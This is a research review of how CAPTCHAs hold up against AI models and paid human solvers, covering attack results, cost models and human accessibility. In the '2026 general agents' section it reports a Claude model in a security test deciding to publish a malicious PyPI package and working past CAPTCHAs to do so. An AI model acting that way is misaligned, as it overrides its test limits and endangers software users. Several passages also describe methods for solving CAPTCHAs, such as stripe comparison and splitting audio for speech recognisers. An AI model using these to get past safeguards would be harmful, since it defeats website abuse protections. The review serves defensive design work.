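
Other distortions might still be easier for people than for models. Li and colleagues set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a standard vision model would do no better than guessing, so people also struggled with some of the pictures. Participants had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture, less than a CAPTCHA user can take. By contrast, people easily recognised shapes hidden in moving noise, while every general model tested failed.

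A new task is usually harder for the attacker to adapt to than a new distortion, though some skills carry over. After fine-tuning, the *CaptchaArena* model solved only 13.6% of puzzles of unfamiliar types, but the ReCAP models in *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* scored 14.5 and 11.4 percentage points higher than their untrained versions on 26 real-world types. A new task is also more work for the operator, who has to design it, explain it to users and check that they can do it.

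### How often the defence must change

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, relates the attacker's delay to the operator's schedule. Suppose the operator changes the defence every T days and the attacker needs a days to adapt. If the solver fails completely until then and works normally afterwards, it works for this share of the time:

max(0, 1 − a/T).

Suppose the attacker needs 200 labelled challenges, roughly the number that produced most of the recovery in Salman and Bicakci's experiment, and sees 2,000 a day. Collecting 200 takes 0.1 day. If the defence changes every 30 days, the solver works for 1 − 0.1/30, or about 99.7%, of the time. Labelling and training add to the delay, as does serving several new transformations at once. If the operator mixes 20 of them equally, the attacker needs two days to collect 200 examples of each.

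| Attacker's delay | Change every 30 days | Every 7 days | Every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 day (collection only) | 99.7% | 98.6% | 90.0% |
| 1.1 days (with one day for labelling and training) | 96.3% | 84.3% | 0% |
| 3 days (20 transformations, with one day for labelling and training) | 90.0% | 57.1% | 0% |

Changing the transformation monthly barely interrupts the attack in any of these cases. Changing it daily can stop the attack, but the operator then needs a new transformation every day, and each must be easy for people. The operator can't reuse old ones, because the attacker can keep the solvers trained on them or include the old examples in later training.

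Frequent changes also make each pass more expensive for the attacker. Suppose adapting to each change costs $30 and a working solver passes 1,000 challenges a day. If the solver takes 0.1 day to work again after a change, a monthly change spreads that $30 over 29,900 passes, or about 0.1 cents each. A daily change spreads it over 900 passes, or about 3.3 cents each.

Changing the defence more often can make automated solving more expensive, but once it costs more than hiring people, further changes give no extra protection against attackers willing to pay them. In *COGNITION*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) cite prices of about 0.5 to 2 cents per challenge for human solving services, with 80% to 90% of answers correct.

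The model leaves out several things that matter in practice. A solver often keeps part of its accuracy after a change, which favours the attacker. The attacker may also take time to notice the change, or the solver may never regain its old pass rate. The delay for a completely new task could be much longer than three days, and researchers have seldom measured it.

### Requiring several cues

An operator can also combine cues, for example by showing part of a code as a hidden image and part through movement. If the user needs every cue and errors on them are independent, the success rates multiply. A solver that reads two cues 90% of the time and a third 50% of the time passes

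0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 40.5%

of challenges. Given three tries at fresh challenges, it passes at least once with a probability of 1 − (1 − 0.405)³, or about 79%. People who read each cue 98% of the time pass about 94% on a single try.

Most of the protection in this example comes from the hardest cue. With that cue alone, the solver would pass 50% of the time and people 98%. Adding the other two cues lowers the solver's pass rate by less than ten percentage points and people's by four. A challenge would need seven cues that the solver reads half the time to push its pass rate below 1%, and people would pass 87% of the time. If the solver read each cue 90% of the time, the challenge would need 44 cues, and people would pass only 41% of the time.

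Independence is a strong assumption. If small pictures make every cue harder to read, the failures will tend to occur on the same challenges, and the solver will pass more often than the formula predicts. With the same three success rates, the solver's overall pass rate could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, depending on how the errors overlap.

Combining cues adds to the attacker's training effort rather than multiplying it. An attacker can train a separate recogniser for each cue, so three cues that each need 500 labels require about 1,500 labels in total.

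The calculation changes if any one cue reveals the whole answer. If a word stands out from its background by both colour and movement, a solver can use the colour and ignore the movement, so the challenge is only as hard as its easiest cue. In the example above, the solver would pass at least 90% of the time. NuCaptcha had this weakness because its moving letters were also visible in every frame.

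Duplicate cues can still be worthwhile because they let more people use a website. Many sites offer an audio challenge to people who can't see the pictures. An attacker can choose whichever version is easier to solve, so the operator has to make both strong.

### Combining defences that are weak separately

In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. In their experiments, a defender protected an image classifier and an attacker computed perturbations to fool it, the reverse of the usual roles in a CAPTCHA. One of the defences, feature squeezing, compares the classifier's answer for the original picture with its answers for two simplified copies, one with fewer colours and one smoothed, and rejects the picture if the answers differ too much. Its designers had reported 99.74% accuracy in telling ordinary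 pictures from perturbed ones when attackers did not know about the defence.

He et al. took the defence into account when they computed their perturbations, and fooled it on every picture they tried. On handwritten digits, they had to change the picture 23% more to fool the combined defence than to fool colour reduction alone. On small photographs, they needed less change to fool the combined defence than to fool colour reduction alone.

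They also combined three detectors from unrelated research groups and rejected a picture if any detector flagged it. This increased the average size of the perturbation needed from 0.11 to 0.18, which was still too small for people to notice. Perturbations made to fool one detector also fooled another between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair. The detectors tended to fail on the same pictures, so a formula that assumed independent errors would have overstated their combined strength.

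*ATHENA* (2020) reports more encouraging results from a group of classifiers that each receive a differently transformed copy of the picture and then vote. Sets of two or three transformations were rarely effective against every kind of attack, but the transformations in larger, more varied sets could make up for one another's weaknesses. A CAPTCHA can't easily copy this approach because each added cue that users must read gives them another chance to fail, whereas an added classifier requires nothing of them.

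The attacker in He and colleagues' experiments could alter the picture until the defence failed, but a CAPTCHA solver has to answer whatever picture it receives, so their results don't apply directly to CAPTCHAs. The experiments still show why a designer should test the finished combination against an attacker who knows about all its parts.

### The two components of DualMirage

*DualMirage*, a 2026 design, combines two defences in one image. The first is a contour illusion, which hides a digit or a portrait in a pattern of stripes. The stripes inside the figure don't line up with those outside it, so people see an outline that isn't drawn. The second is an adversarial perturbation that steers a model towards a characteristic answer, which can reveal that a model is responding.

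People passed 95.8% of the challenges on average, and the design blocked up to 100% of attempts by five general models. The perturbation had the intended effect 58.8% of the time when its designers had access to the target model, and 21.9% of the time when they did not.

On digits, the contour illusion accounted for most of the blocking, and adding the perturbations gave little extra protection, though it may have helped to identify models. On a version that used ordinary photographs, models still passed 6.7% of attempts against the complete design, well above the usual 1% threshold.

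The designers used 64-by-64-pixel portraits because models recognised the figures better in larger ones, and GPT models often recognised them at higher resolution. Some of the protection may therefore have come from the small size of the pictures rather than the illusion.

A program might recover the figures without recognising them first. In the digit challenges the stripes are horizontal and repeat every four pixels. A simplified column of twelve pixels, with the figure at pixels 5 to 8 and white as 1, could look like this:

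| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular stripes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Challenge | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Differs from regular stripes | – | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – |

Averaging pixels 1 to 4, 5 to 8 and 9 to 12 would hide this figure, because the three blocks have the same average brightness. An ordinary blur would leave only a dark patch at one edge of the figure and a bright patch at the other, but comparing the challenge with regular stripes exposes the whole figure. If the operator changed the width or angle of the stripes, the program could try each likely setting. The results for general models don't measure how well *DualMirage* would resist such a program, or a network trained on striped pictures.

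The perturbation is slower to replace. Computing it took one to five hours on two high-end graphics processors, and the designers did this in advance rather than for each visitor. An attacker could switch to another model in less time.

### COGNITION's advice to operators

Wang and colleagues tested seven general models on 378 puzzles of 18 types from *Open CaptchaWorld*. Based on the failures, they recommend puzzles that require a precise click rather than a choice between tiles, and puzzles that combine recognition with counting or simple sums. For stronger protection, they recommend challenges that require several of these skills at once. They also advise operators to check that people can still pass, watch for sudden jumps in the success rate, and regularly change the drawing style and wording. They warn that fixed templates eventually become vulnerable to fine-tuning.

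To test the advice, the researchers changed a puzzle in which the user picks out an animal. In the new version, the user has to click within 15 pixels of the right point on every visible eye. Some animals appear from the side, so solving the puzzle also requires working out whether one or two eyes are visible.

| Model | Original puzzle | New version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | Over 95% | 0% |
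| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Over 90% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 90% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | Over 80% | 20.0% |

The models sometimes clicked on the cheek of an animal in profile, as if it had a second eye there, and sometimes clicked too far from the visible eye. Wang and colleagues treat the result as a success because every model's pass rate stayed below their 40% threshold. That standard is lenient, since at 23.3% Claude would pass at least once in three independent tries about 55% of the time. Wang and colleagues also argue that people should find the new puzzle easy, but they give no human pass rate for it.

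Nobody trained a solver on the new puzzle. In the wider study, the attackers left the model itself unchanged but improved its instructions, showed it two solved examples or gave it a memory of its earlier attempts. On nine difficult CAPTCHA types, GPT-5 with memory passed within three tries 24.4% of the time, compared with an estimated 21.0% without memory.

The later *CaptchaArena* experiments suggest how much training could change a solver's results. *CaptchaArena* includes the six puzzle types that Wang and colleagues identified as hard, with different pictures. The table compares GPT-5 with a much smaller model trained on 600 puzzles of each type.

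| Type | GPT-5 in *COGNITION*, not trained on the puzzles | Nine-billion-parameter model in *CaptchaArena*, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Click Order | 10% | 93.2% |
| Rotation Match | 0% | 91.5% |
| Pick Area | 20% | 59.8% |
| Place Dot | 15% | 16.1% |
| Patch Select | 30% | 9.6% |
| Dice Count | 0% | 5.7% |

The two studies used different puzzles and interfaces, so small differences in their results mean little. But three of the six types were clearly much easier for a trained model, including two that require precise clicks. Place Dot also soon became easier, since GPT-5.4 passed most of those puzzles without fine-tuning. Puzzles that require counting all the dice or selecting every patch remained more difficult.

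*CaptchaMind* gives similar evidence. Existing methods consistently failed the puzzles that required them to capture fine visual detail or compare regions, but the paper's own trained model passed 71.0% of real-world challenges. This suggests that training can reduce a weakness shared by many general models.

Wang and colleagues also argue that their tests set an upper limit on what agents built from these models could do, because tools can't help a model that fails to find the right coordinates or count correctly. Sun and colleagues' results cast doubt on this, because the same models did much better when they had to list and count the objects first. Sun and colleagues' system also beat an earlier specialised solver by 9.2 to 12.3 points on another set of puzzles.

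Changing the style of the artwork probably helps more than rewording the instructions. One suggested rewording replaces "Select the largest region" with a request for the area with the maximum surface, but a language model should interpret both correctly. New artwork considerably lowered the fine-tuned *CaptchaArena* model's score on familiar puzzle types, although the attacker can then train on that style as well.

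### Next-Gen CAPTCHAs and unlimited puzzles

*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo et al., 2026) presents 27 families of puzzle designed for use against GUI agents. In 25 of the families, programs generate the puzzles and their answers, so an operator can produce as many as it needs. The user might assemble a moving jigsaw, count the holes in a shape, match shadows to a light source or read text that is visible only in motion. The paper recommends changing the pictures regularly so that solvers can't memorise them.

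The families came from a larger pool tested on Gemini 3 Flash and on people. A family stayed in the collection only if the model passed fewer than 30% of its trial puzzles and people passed more than 90%. This selection partly explains the low scores that followed, although the final test included other models.

GPT-5.2 did best of the AI systems tested, passing 5.9% of 135 puzzles. Participants with a computing background passed 98.8%. Eight other participants, aged from their teens to their eighties, passed 85.2%. Newer models have since replaced all the AI systems in the test.

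In tests by Liu and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash attempted all 519 puzzles for $6.50 and passed 3.2%, or about 40 cents per pass. That is still more than a human solving service charges. GPT-5.2's attempts cost $3,122, or about $390 per pass, and Liu and colleagues argue from this that attacks would be ruinously expensive. Neither figure applies to a small trained solver that runs on the attacker's own computer.

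The study did include one adaptive attack, in which Gemini 3 Pro read the code that generates, displays and checks the puzzles and wrote a hint for each family. With these hints, Gemini 3 Flash's pass rate rose from 3.2% to 6.4%. The gain came from Red Dot, a family where users click red dots as they appear. Flash's score on it rose from 15% to 100%, while its average on the other 26 families hardly changed.

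This is a stronger test than giving the model only the user's instructions, because the attacker had seen the code. But a written hint can make the task clear without improving the model's ability to see a shape or track a moving object. Liu and colleagues did not fine-tune a solver on the output of their generators, so the low score with hints is weak evidence of how well the puzzles would resist a trained solver. Six of the families hide shapes in moving noise, much as SpookyBench does, and a program that compares neighbouring frames would be an obvious attack to try.

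Generating endless puzzles prevents an attacker from storing the answers to a fixed set, but a solver can still train on examples from the generator, or an imitation of it, and learn the rules and visual patterns that all the puzzles in a family share.

Many puzzle families make the attacker's work harder only if the solver has to handle most of them. If a website served all 27 equally often and let visitors request another puzzle, a solver that knew only Red Dot could skip the rest. One puzzle in 27, or 3.7%, would be Red Dot, which the model with the hint passed every time. To prevent this, an operator could limit how often visitors skip, or require them to pass puzzles from several families in a row. A solver with a 6.4% chance of passing each puzzle would pass two in a row about 0.4% of the time. People who passed each puzzle 85.2% of the time, the rate for Liu and colleagues' second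 group, would pass both about 73% of the time.

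## Observations of deployed CAPTCHAs and their human users

The value of changing a CAPTCHA depends on how quickly attackers adapt and on what they would otherwise pay people to solve it. Laboratory studies mostly have to assume these values, but a few researchers have measured them on live services. Others have measured how well ordinary users cope with the same CAPTCHAs.

### Solving software and changing text tests

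In *Re: CAPTCHAs*, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) studied the trade in CAPTCHA answers. They bought answers from eight services, signed up as workers for two of them, and tested two solving programs.

Jonathan Wilkins wrote the program reCaptchaOCR to read the distorted words in the early 2008 version of reCAPTCHA. It scored 30% on 100 challenges from that version and 18% on 100 from late 2009, while people scored 75% to 90%. A blog post drew attention to the program on 15 December 2009. By 24 January 2010 reCAPTCHA had changed its text again, and Wilkins did not update the program.

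This is weak evidence that the change defeated attackers in general. The samples were small, and Wilkins had written the program only to show that such an attack was possible, so he had little reason to maintain it. Another developer was already offering software to solve the new version for $6,500, but Motoyama and colleagues did not buy it, so they could not check whether it worked.

The other program, Xrumer, sold for $540 and posted spam on web forums. In October 2008 it could solve the standard tests of four widely used forum packages. At least two of the packages soon had new tests that defeated it, and by 2010 it could solve the standard test of only one major package. Its author had meanwhile connected it to human solving services. Motoyama and colleagues inferred from this that updating the solver no longer met customers' needs.

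CAPTCHAs arguably reverse the usual roles in computer security. Spammers and virus writers produce new material, and defenders have the harder job of recognising it. With a CAPTCHA, the operator produces the new material and the attacker has to recognise it.

They considered a hypothetical new solver that cost $10,000 to write and passed 30% of challenges, and compared it with workers who charged 50 cents per thousand. The solver would become cheaper only after 20 million correct answers, or about 65 million attempts. They estimated that the whole industry could solve roughly a million challenges a day. The owner of one solving service told them he had tried software and given up because each solver stopped working too soon.

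The upfront cost has since fallen. Ye and colleagues' method needed only 500 labelled challenges per test. Assuming such a solver cost $500 in total, it would pay for itself after a million correct answers at the same wage.

The market has also become more concentrated. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) cites a count of 15.2 million websites with CAPTCHAs, 97.3% of which used Google's reCAPTCHA. A solver for reCAPTCHA has far more potential customers than a solver for a single forum package. Concentration also helps Google, which can stop a solver from working on all those sites with a single change.

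Motoyama and colleagues' observations also cast doubt on the 1% pass rate at which researchers usually call a test broken. Many forums blocked an internet address after five to seven failed attempts. A solver that passes 1% of challenges fails six in a row 94% of the time, compared with about 12% for one that passes 30%. A widely used solver with a low pass rate also lowers the site's overall success rate, which alerts an attentive operator. The 1% threshold is reasonable only where failed attempts have almost no consequences for the attacker.

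### The price of human solvers

The eight CAPTCHA-solving services that Motoyama and colleagues used in 2009 and 2010 charged between $1 and $20 per thousand answers. Some workers earned as little as 50 cents per thousand, compared with as much as $10 in 2007. All but one of the services got 86% to 89% of their answers right, and the median answer took 14 seconds.

The cheapest answers now seem to cost more. In 2025, Wang and colleagues cited prices of 0.5 to 2 cents per challenge, or $5 to $20 per thousand. These prices are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the tests have changed, and picking out tiles or dragging a puzzle piece usually takes longer than typing a word.

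Human labour limits how much any perceptual defence can cost an attacker. A trained solver costs c/p + F/N per pass, counting both the attempts and the upfront work. If people sell correct answers at a price h, an attacker who can use either pays

min(c/p + F/N, h).

Suppose people solve CAPTCHAs for $5 per thousand and a trained solver costs $1 per thousand. If the operator hides the signal better and raises the solver's cost to $4, the attack becomes four times as expensive. Raising the solver's cost to $50 would add only one more dollar, because the attacker would switch to people at $5. Once the solver costs more than $5, hiding the signal better doesn't affect this attacker, though it may still annoy customers.

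Even at a few dollars per thousand answers, CAPTCHAs can stop some abuse. Motoyama and colleagues give the example of a spammer who opens email accounts to advertise medicines. An earlier study estimated that such spam earns about $0.00001 per message. If CAPTCHA answers cost $1 per thousand, a new account has to send about 100 messages to earn back that cost. At $10 per thousand, it has to send 1,000, and the email provider might close it before then. Motoyama and colleagues therefore describe CAPTCHAs as a drag on attackers' profits, which gives slower and more intrusive checks time to work.

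Krebs on Security (2012) called CAPTCHAs ineffective against automated account creation as long as people would solve them for pennies a day. This is true for attackers who earn more from each account than the answer costs, but CAPTCHAs still deter those who would earn less.

Human solvers also adapt to new tests. Microsoft put Asirra, its test with photographs of cats and dogs, on one of its websites on 8 December 2009. Less than six weeks later, one solving service offered Asirra answers at $4 per thousand, twice its normal price. Its workers solved 46.5% of the challenges that Motoyama and colleagues sent, with a median time of 39 seconds. At another service, which received a homemade version without warning, workers solved 39.9% on average and made fewer mistakes as the days went by. Asirra therefore raised the price and lowered the success rate for a while, but did not keep paid solvers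 out.

A perceptual test can't keep paid solvers out for long, because they see and hear as well as customers do. A language test separates solvers from customers somewhat better. When Motoyama and colleagues wrote the digits of a challenge as English words, five of the six solving services still in operation got between 38% and 62% right, and the sixth got under 5%. One solving service used the same idea to protect itself, requiring new customers to type the name of Russia's prime minister in Cyrillic. Few international websites could use such a test without losing genuine visitors.

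Software has some advantages that the price comparison leaves out. In a test, the largest service answered up to 41 challenges per second and may have been able to answer more, but workers still need several seconds for each one. An attacker who needs thousands of answers within a minute, or one answer within two seconds, may be willing to pay more for software. Hiding the signal better can still matter against that attacker, even when software already costs more than human workers.

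### Google's audio challenge

reCAPTCHA offers an audio challenge because, as The Register's *Google-whisperers beat reCaptcha voice challenge with 90% success rate* (2019) explains, people who use a screen reader can't see where to tick its box. In 2017 the challenge was a series of spoken digits.

*unCaptcha* (Bock, Patel and colleagues, 2017) attacked reCAPTCHA's audio challenge without training a recogniser. The program split each recording into single digits and sent each piece to several free speech recognition services. It then converted the replies to digits, counting "true" as "two", for instance, and took a weighted vote. On more than 450 challenges from live websites, it was right 85.15% of the time and took an average of 5.42 seconds, less than the time needed to play the recording.

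After the researchers informed Google, it replaced the digits with spoken phrases and improved its detection of automated browsers. The original program stopped working, but by June 2018 the researchers could solve the new challenges too. On 28 December 2018, Bock and colleagues announced a second version that was about 90% accurate.

Changing from digits to phrases had made the audio easier for programs to transcribe. The second program no longer had to cut up the recording or guess which digit a word resembled, because a single request to one free service was enough. Speech recognisers are trained mainly on people talking in phrases and sentences, so Google had moved its test closer to what they already did well. Any protection the update gave at first may have come mostly from the browser detection.

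reCAPTCHA's text and audio changes had opposite effects on existing attacks. New lettering lowered the accuracy of a solver built for the old lettering, while new audio raised the accuracy of general recognisers. A change helps the operator only if it takes the challenge away from what the attacker's model has learned, and an operator can check this by running the new version through current models before release.

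### General agents in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. In a partner's test, Claude Mythos 5 was told that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected. The model decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, a public repository of Python software, which required an account.

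It made that decision by its 69th action but published the package only after nearly 1,400 actions. CAPTCHAs caused part of the delay. It also took hundreds of actions to find an email provider that PyPI accepted and to look for a phone number.

In a news report, *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*, Capelouto (2026) describes a model stumped by tests that appear in a 1,022-page record of its reasoning. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports in *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026) that the model read a five-letter text challenge correctly but struggled for a long time with puzzles from the service hCaptcha, such as finding the odd one out among animals. After the model learned to solve them, the site kept rejecting its answers because it reasoned for more than two minutes and the challenge expired. The model passed once it answered faster.

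Two days before those news reports, the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reported in *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码* (2026) that GPT-6 had passed all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a browser game by Neal Agarwal. The levels parody CAPTCHAs with tasks such as finding a figure hidden in a crowd, drawing a perfect circle or parking a car. Schneier (2026) contrasted the two stories in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, noted that the reports about GPT-6 were unofficial, and found it hard to know what to believe.

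The reports are consistent, since they concern different models and different puzzles, and Mythos 5 eventually passed too. Neither Schneier nor 爱范儿 says how many attempts GPT-6 needed or how long it took. A game that lets a player think and try again is much easier than a live challenge that expires.

The result fits other evidence that newer models are better at clicking in the right place. Earlier models often missed even after recognising the answer. 爱范儿 reports that GPT-6 scored 92.7% without tools on ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark for locating items on a screen, against 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

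Slow reasoning had caused similar failures before. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* tested three general models on reCAPTCHA v2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. GPT-5 did much worse because it repeatedly reasoned past the time limit.

We can infer almost nothing about a trained solver from such failures. Salman and Bicakci's classifier labels a tile in milliseconds, so a two-minute limit wouldn't stop it. Successes are more informative, because a single pass by a general agent proves that software can pass the test. But it doesn't show how often the agent would succeed or whether each pass would cost less than paying a person.

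In a second study, *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, Roundtable compares its own detection product, Proof of Human, with four competitors. The 2026 edition used only 20 runs per agent, so a system that caught an agent in all 20 could still have a true miss rate of about one in seven. All five products are invisible CAPTCHAs, which judge visitors without setting a visual puzzle, so the comparison doesn't measure how hard any picture or sound is to recognise.

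Some operators now rely mainly on such judgments. In 2026 Wikipedia replaced its distorted-letter test with hCaptcha, which shows a visual challenge to only about one user in a thousand, according to 爱范儿. Researchers had reported attacks with pass rates of around 80% on the old test in 2017 and 2018, so published attacks alone evidently don't force an operator to switch.

### How people do on deployed tests

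Searles and colleagues paid 1,000 people to solve ten CAPTCHAs each, using the real providers' tests wherever possible. The table compares the results with the speed and accuracy of automated solvers reported in other papers.

| Test | People, seconds | People, accuracy | Solvers, seconds | Solvers, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA, tick a box | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA, images | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
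| hCaptcha | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | Under 1 | 99.8% |
| Geetest, sliding puzzle | 28–30 | Not available | 5.3 | 96% |
| Arkose Labs, turning or picking objects | 18–42 | Not available | Not available | Not available |

These figures have become a popular argument that programs now beat people at CAPTCHAs, and 爱范儿 repeats them. For two of the tests, they make people look worse than they are:

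- **Ticking a box.** Google let 85% of participants through with a click on the easy setting and 71% on the hard one, and showed the rest pictures. The table's 71–85% seems to be this share, so it reflects Google's suspicion of the visitors and not their mistakes.
- **Distorted text.** Searles and colleagues did not check answers against the true text. They measured how often people who saw the same image agreed. Counting capital and small letters as the same raises agreement from 84% to 93% for simple text, from 50% to 73% for partly covered text, and from 62% to 90% for moving text.

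The image results are better evidence. People got about one in five reCAPTCHA image challenges wrong, whichever difficulty setting the researchers chose.

Half of the participants knew that the study was about CAPTCHAs. The others thought they were testing account registration and met a CAPTCHA each time they submitted a form. On average, the second group took 26.7% longer per CAPTCHA. The groups also differed in pay and workload, so the setting may not explain the whole difference. Most designers test new challenges, such as the hidden-image and motion challenges, on people who know they are testing CAPTCHAs, and may therefore underestimate how long real visitors will take.

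In a further study by Searles and colleagues, 174 of 574 participants (30%) left before the end, although they would have earned money by staying. Those filling in registration forms were more than twice as likely to leave as those who had come to solve CAPTCHAs, and nearly half of those who left did so before solving their first. That works out to about 40% of the registration group giving up, and about one in five doing so without solving any. Some may have disliked the forms more than the CAPTCHAs. A real visitor also wants the account and faces one form instead of ten, so the rate on a live website could be quite different.

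Paid participants are a weak substitute for real visitors in other ways too. All of Searles and colleagues' solving times come from people willing to finish ten CAPTCHAs for a small payment. *Dazed & Confused* (2023) addresses this with a large study of real-world reCAPTCHAv2 users.

### Older, blind and deaf users

Searles and colleagues found that solving time rose by an average of 0.09 seconds per year of age. On that trend, a 70-year-old takes 3.6 seconds longer than a 30-year-old. Age mattered most on hCaptcha, the sliding puzzle and one of the object puzzles. But only 58 of the 1,400 participants were 60 or older, and all of them did paid work online, so the study probably underestimates the difficulty for older people. In Liu and colleagues' test of newer puzzles, a small group that included people in their eighties passed far less often than participants with a computing background.

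There is less evidence on blind users. Searles and colleagues tested no audio CAPTCHAs, but they cite an earlier study in which audio CAPTCHAs took an average of 28.4 seconds and distorted text took 9.8. That study recruited participants from an online job market and a solving service, so it doesn't show how well people who depend on audio would do. Ding and colleagues included 36 visually impaired people in their study of altered speech. All 36 passed, but only after a training session and with a clean recording to compare.

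Deaf people can use visual tests, so they lose access only when a website relies on sound. A website that followed Chong's suggestion that audio has the better long-term prospects would still need an equally strong visual test for deaf visitors. Conversely, unCaptcha showed that harder pictures could not protect websites that also offered an audio challenge.

### How much harder a test can become

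Searles and colleagues found that stronger distortion makes CAPTCHAs harder for people. On hCaptcha, the hard setting used more difficult pictures or more rounds, and people's accuracy fell from 81.4% to 70.6%. Partly covering distorted text lowered agreement among participants' answers by 20 points, even when capitalization was ignored. An operator might accept such a loss if the distortion kept solvers out, but a solver can learn the new distortion from a few thousand examples, and customers can't train in the same way.

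**Frequent change** raises a similar problem. Motoyama and colleagues found that familiarity with a test affected how well workers solved it, and the workers at one service improved with practice on the unfamiliar cat-and-dog test. A paid solver may see a new version hundreds of times on its first day, while a customer may see it once, fail, and get a different one on the next visit. Daily changes could therefore burden customers more than the paid solvers, whose price is the upper limit on what the attack costs.

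Added cues and repeated challenges depend on people passing almost every time. Searles and colleagues measured a rate of 81% for people on reCAPTCHA image challenges. At that rate, only 66% of people would pass two in a row on the first try, if their errors were independent. A solver with the 87.9% rate that Salman and Bicakci measured on live puzzles would pass both 77% of the time. The two studies used different puzzles and scoring, so the exact gap means little, but repetition can't favour people on a test where solvers already do as well. It also doubles the time, from 15–26 seconds to 30–52.

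Motion challenges leave more room for added difficulty, because people passed nearly all of them in the designers' own studies, but blind visitors cannot use them. Requiring both a picture and a sound would be worse, since it would exclude both blind and deaf visitors.
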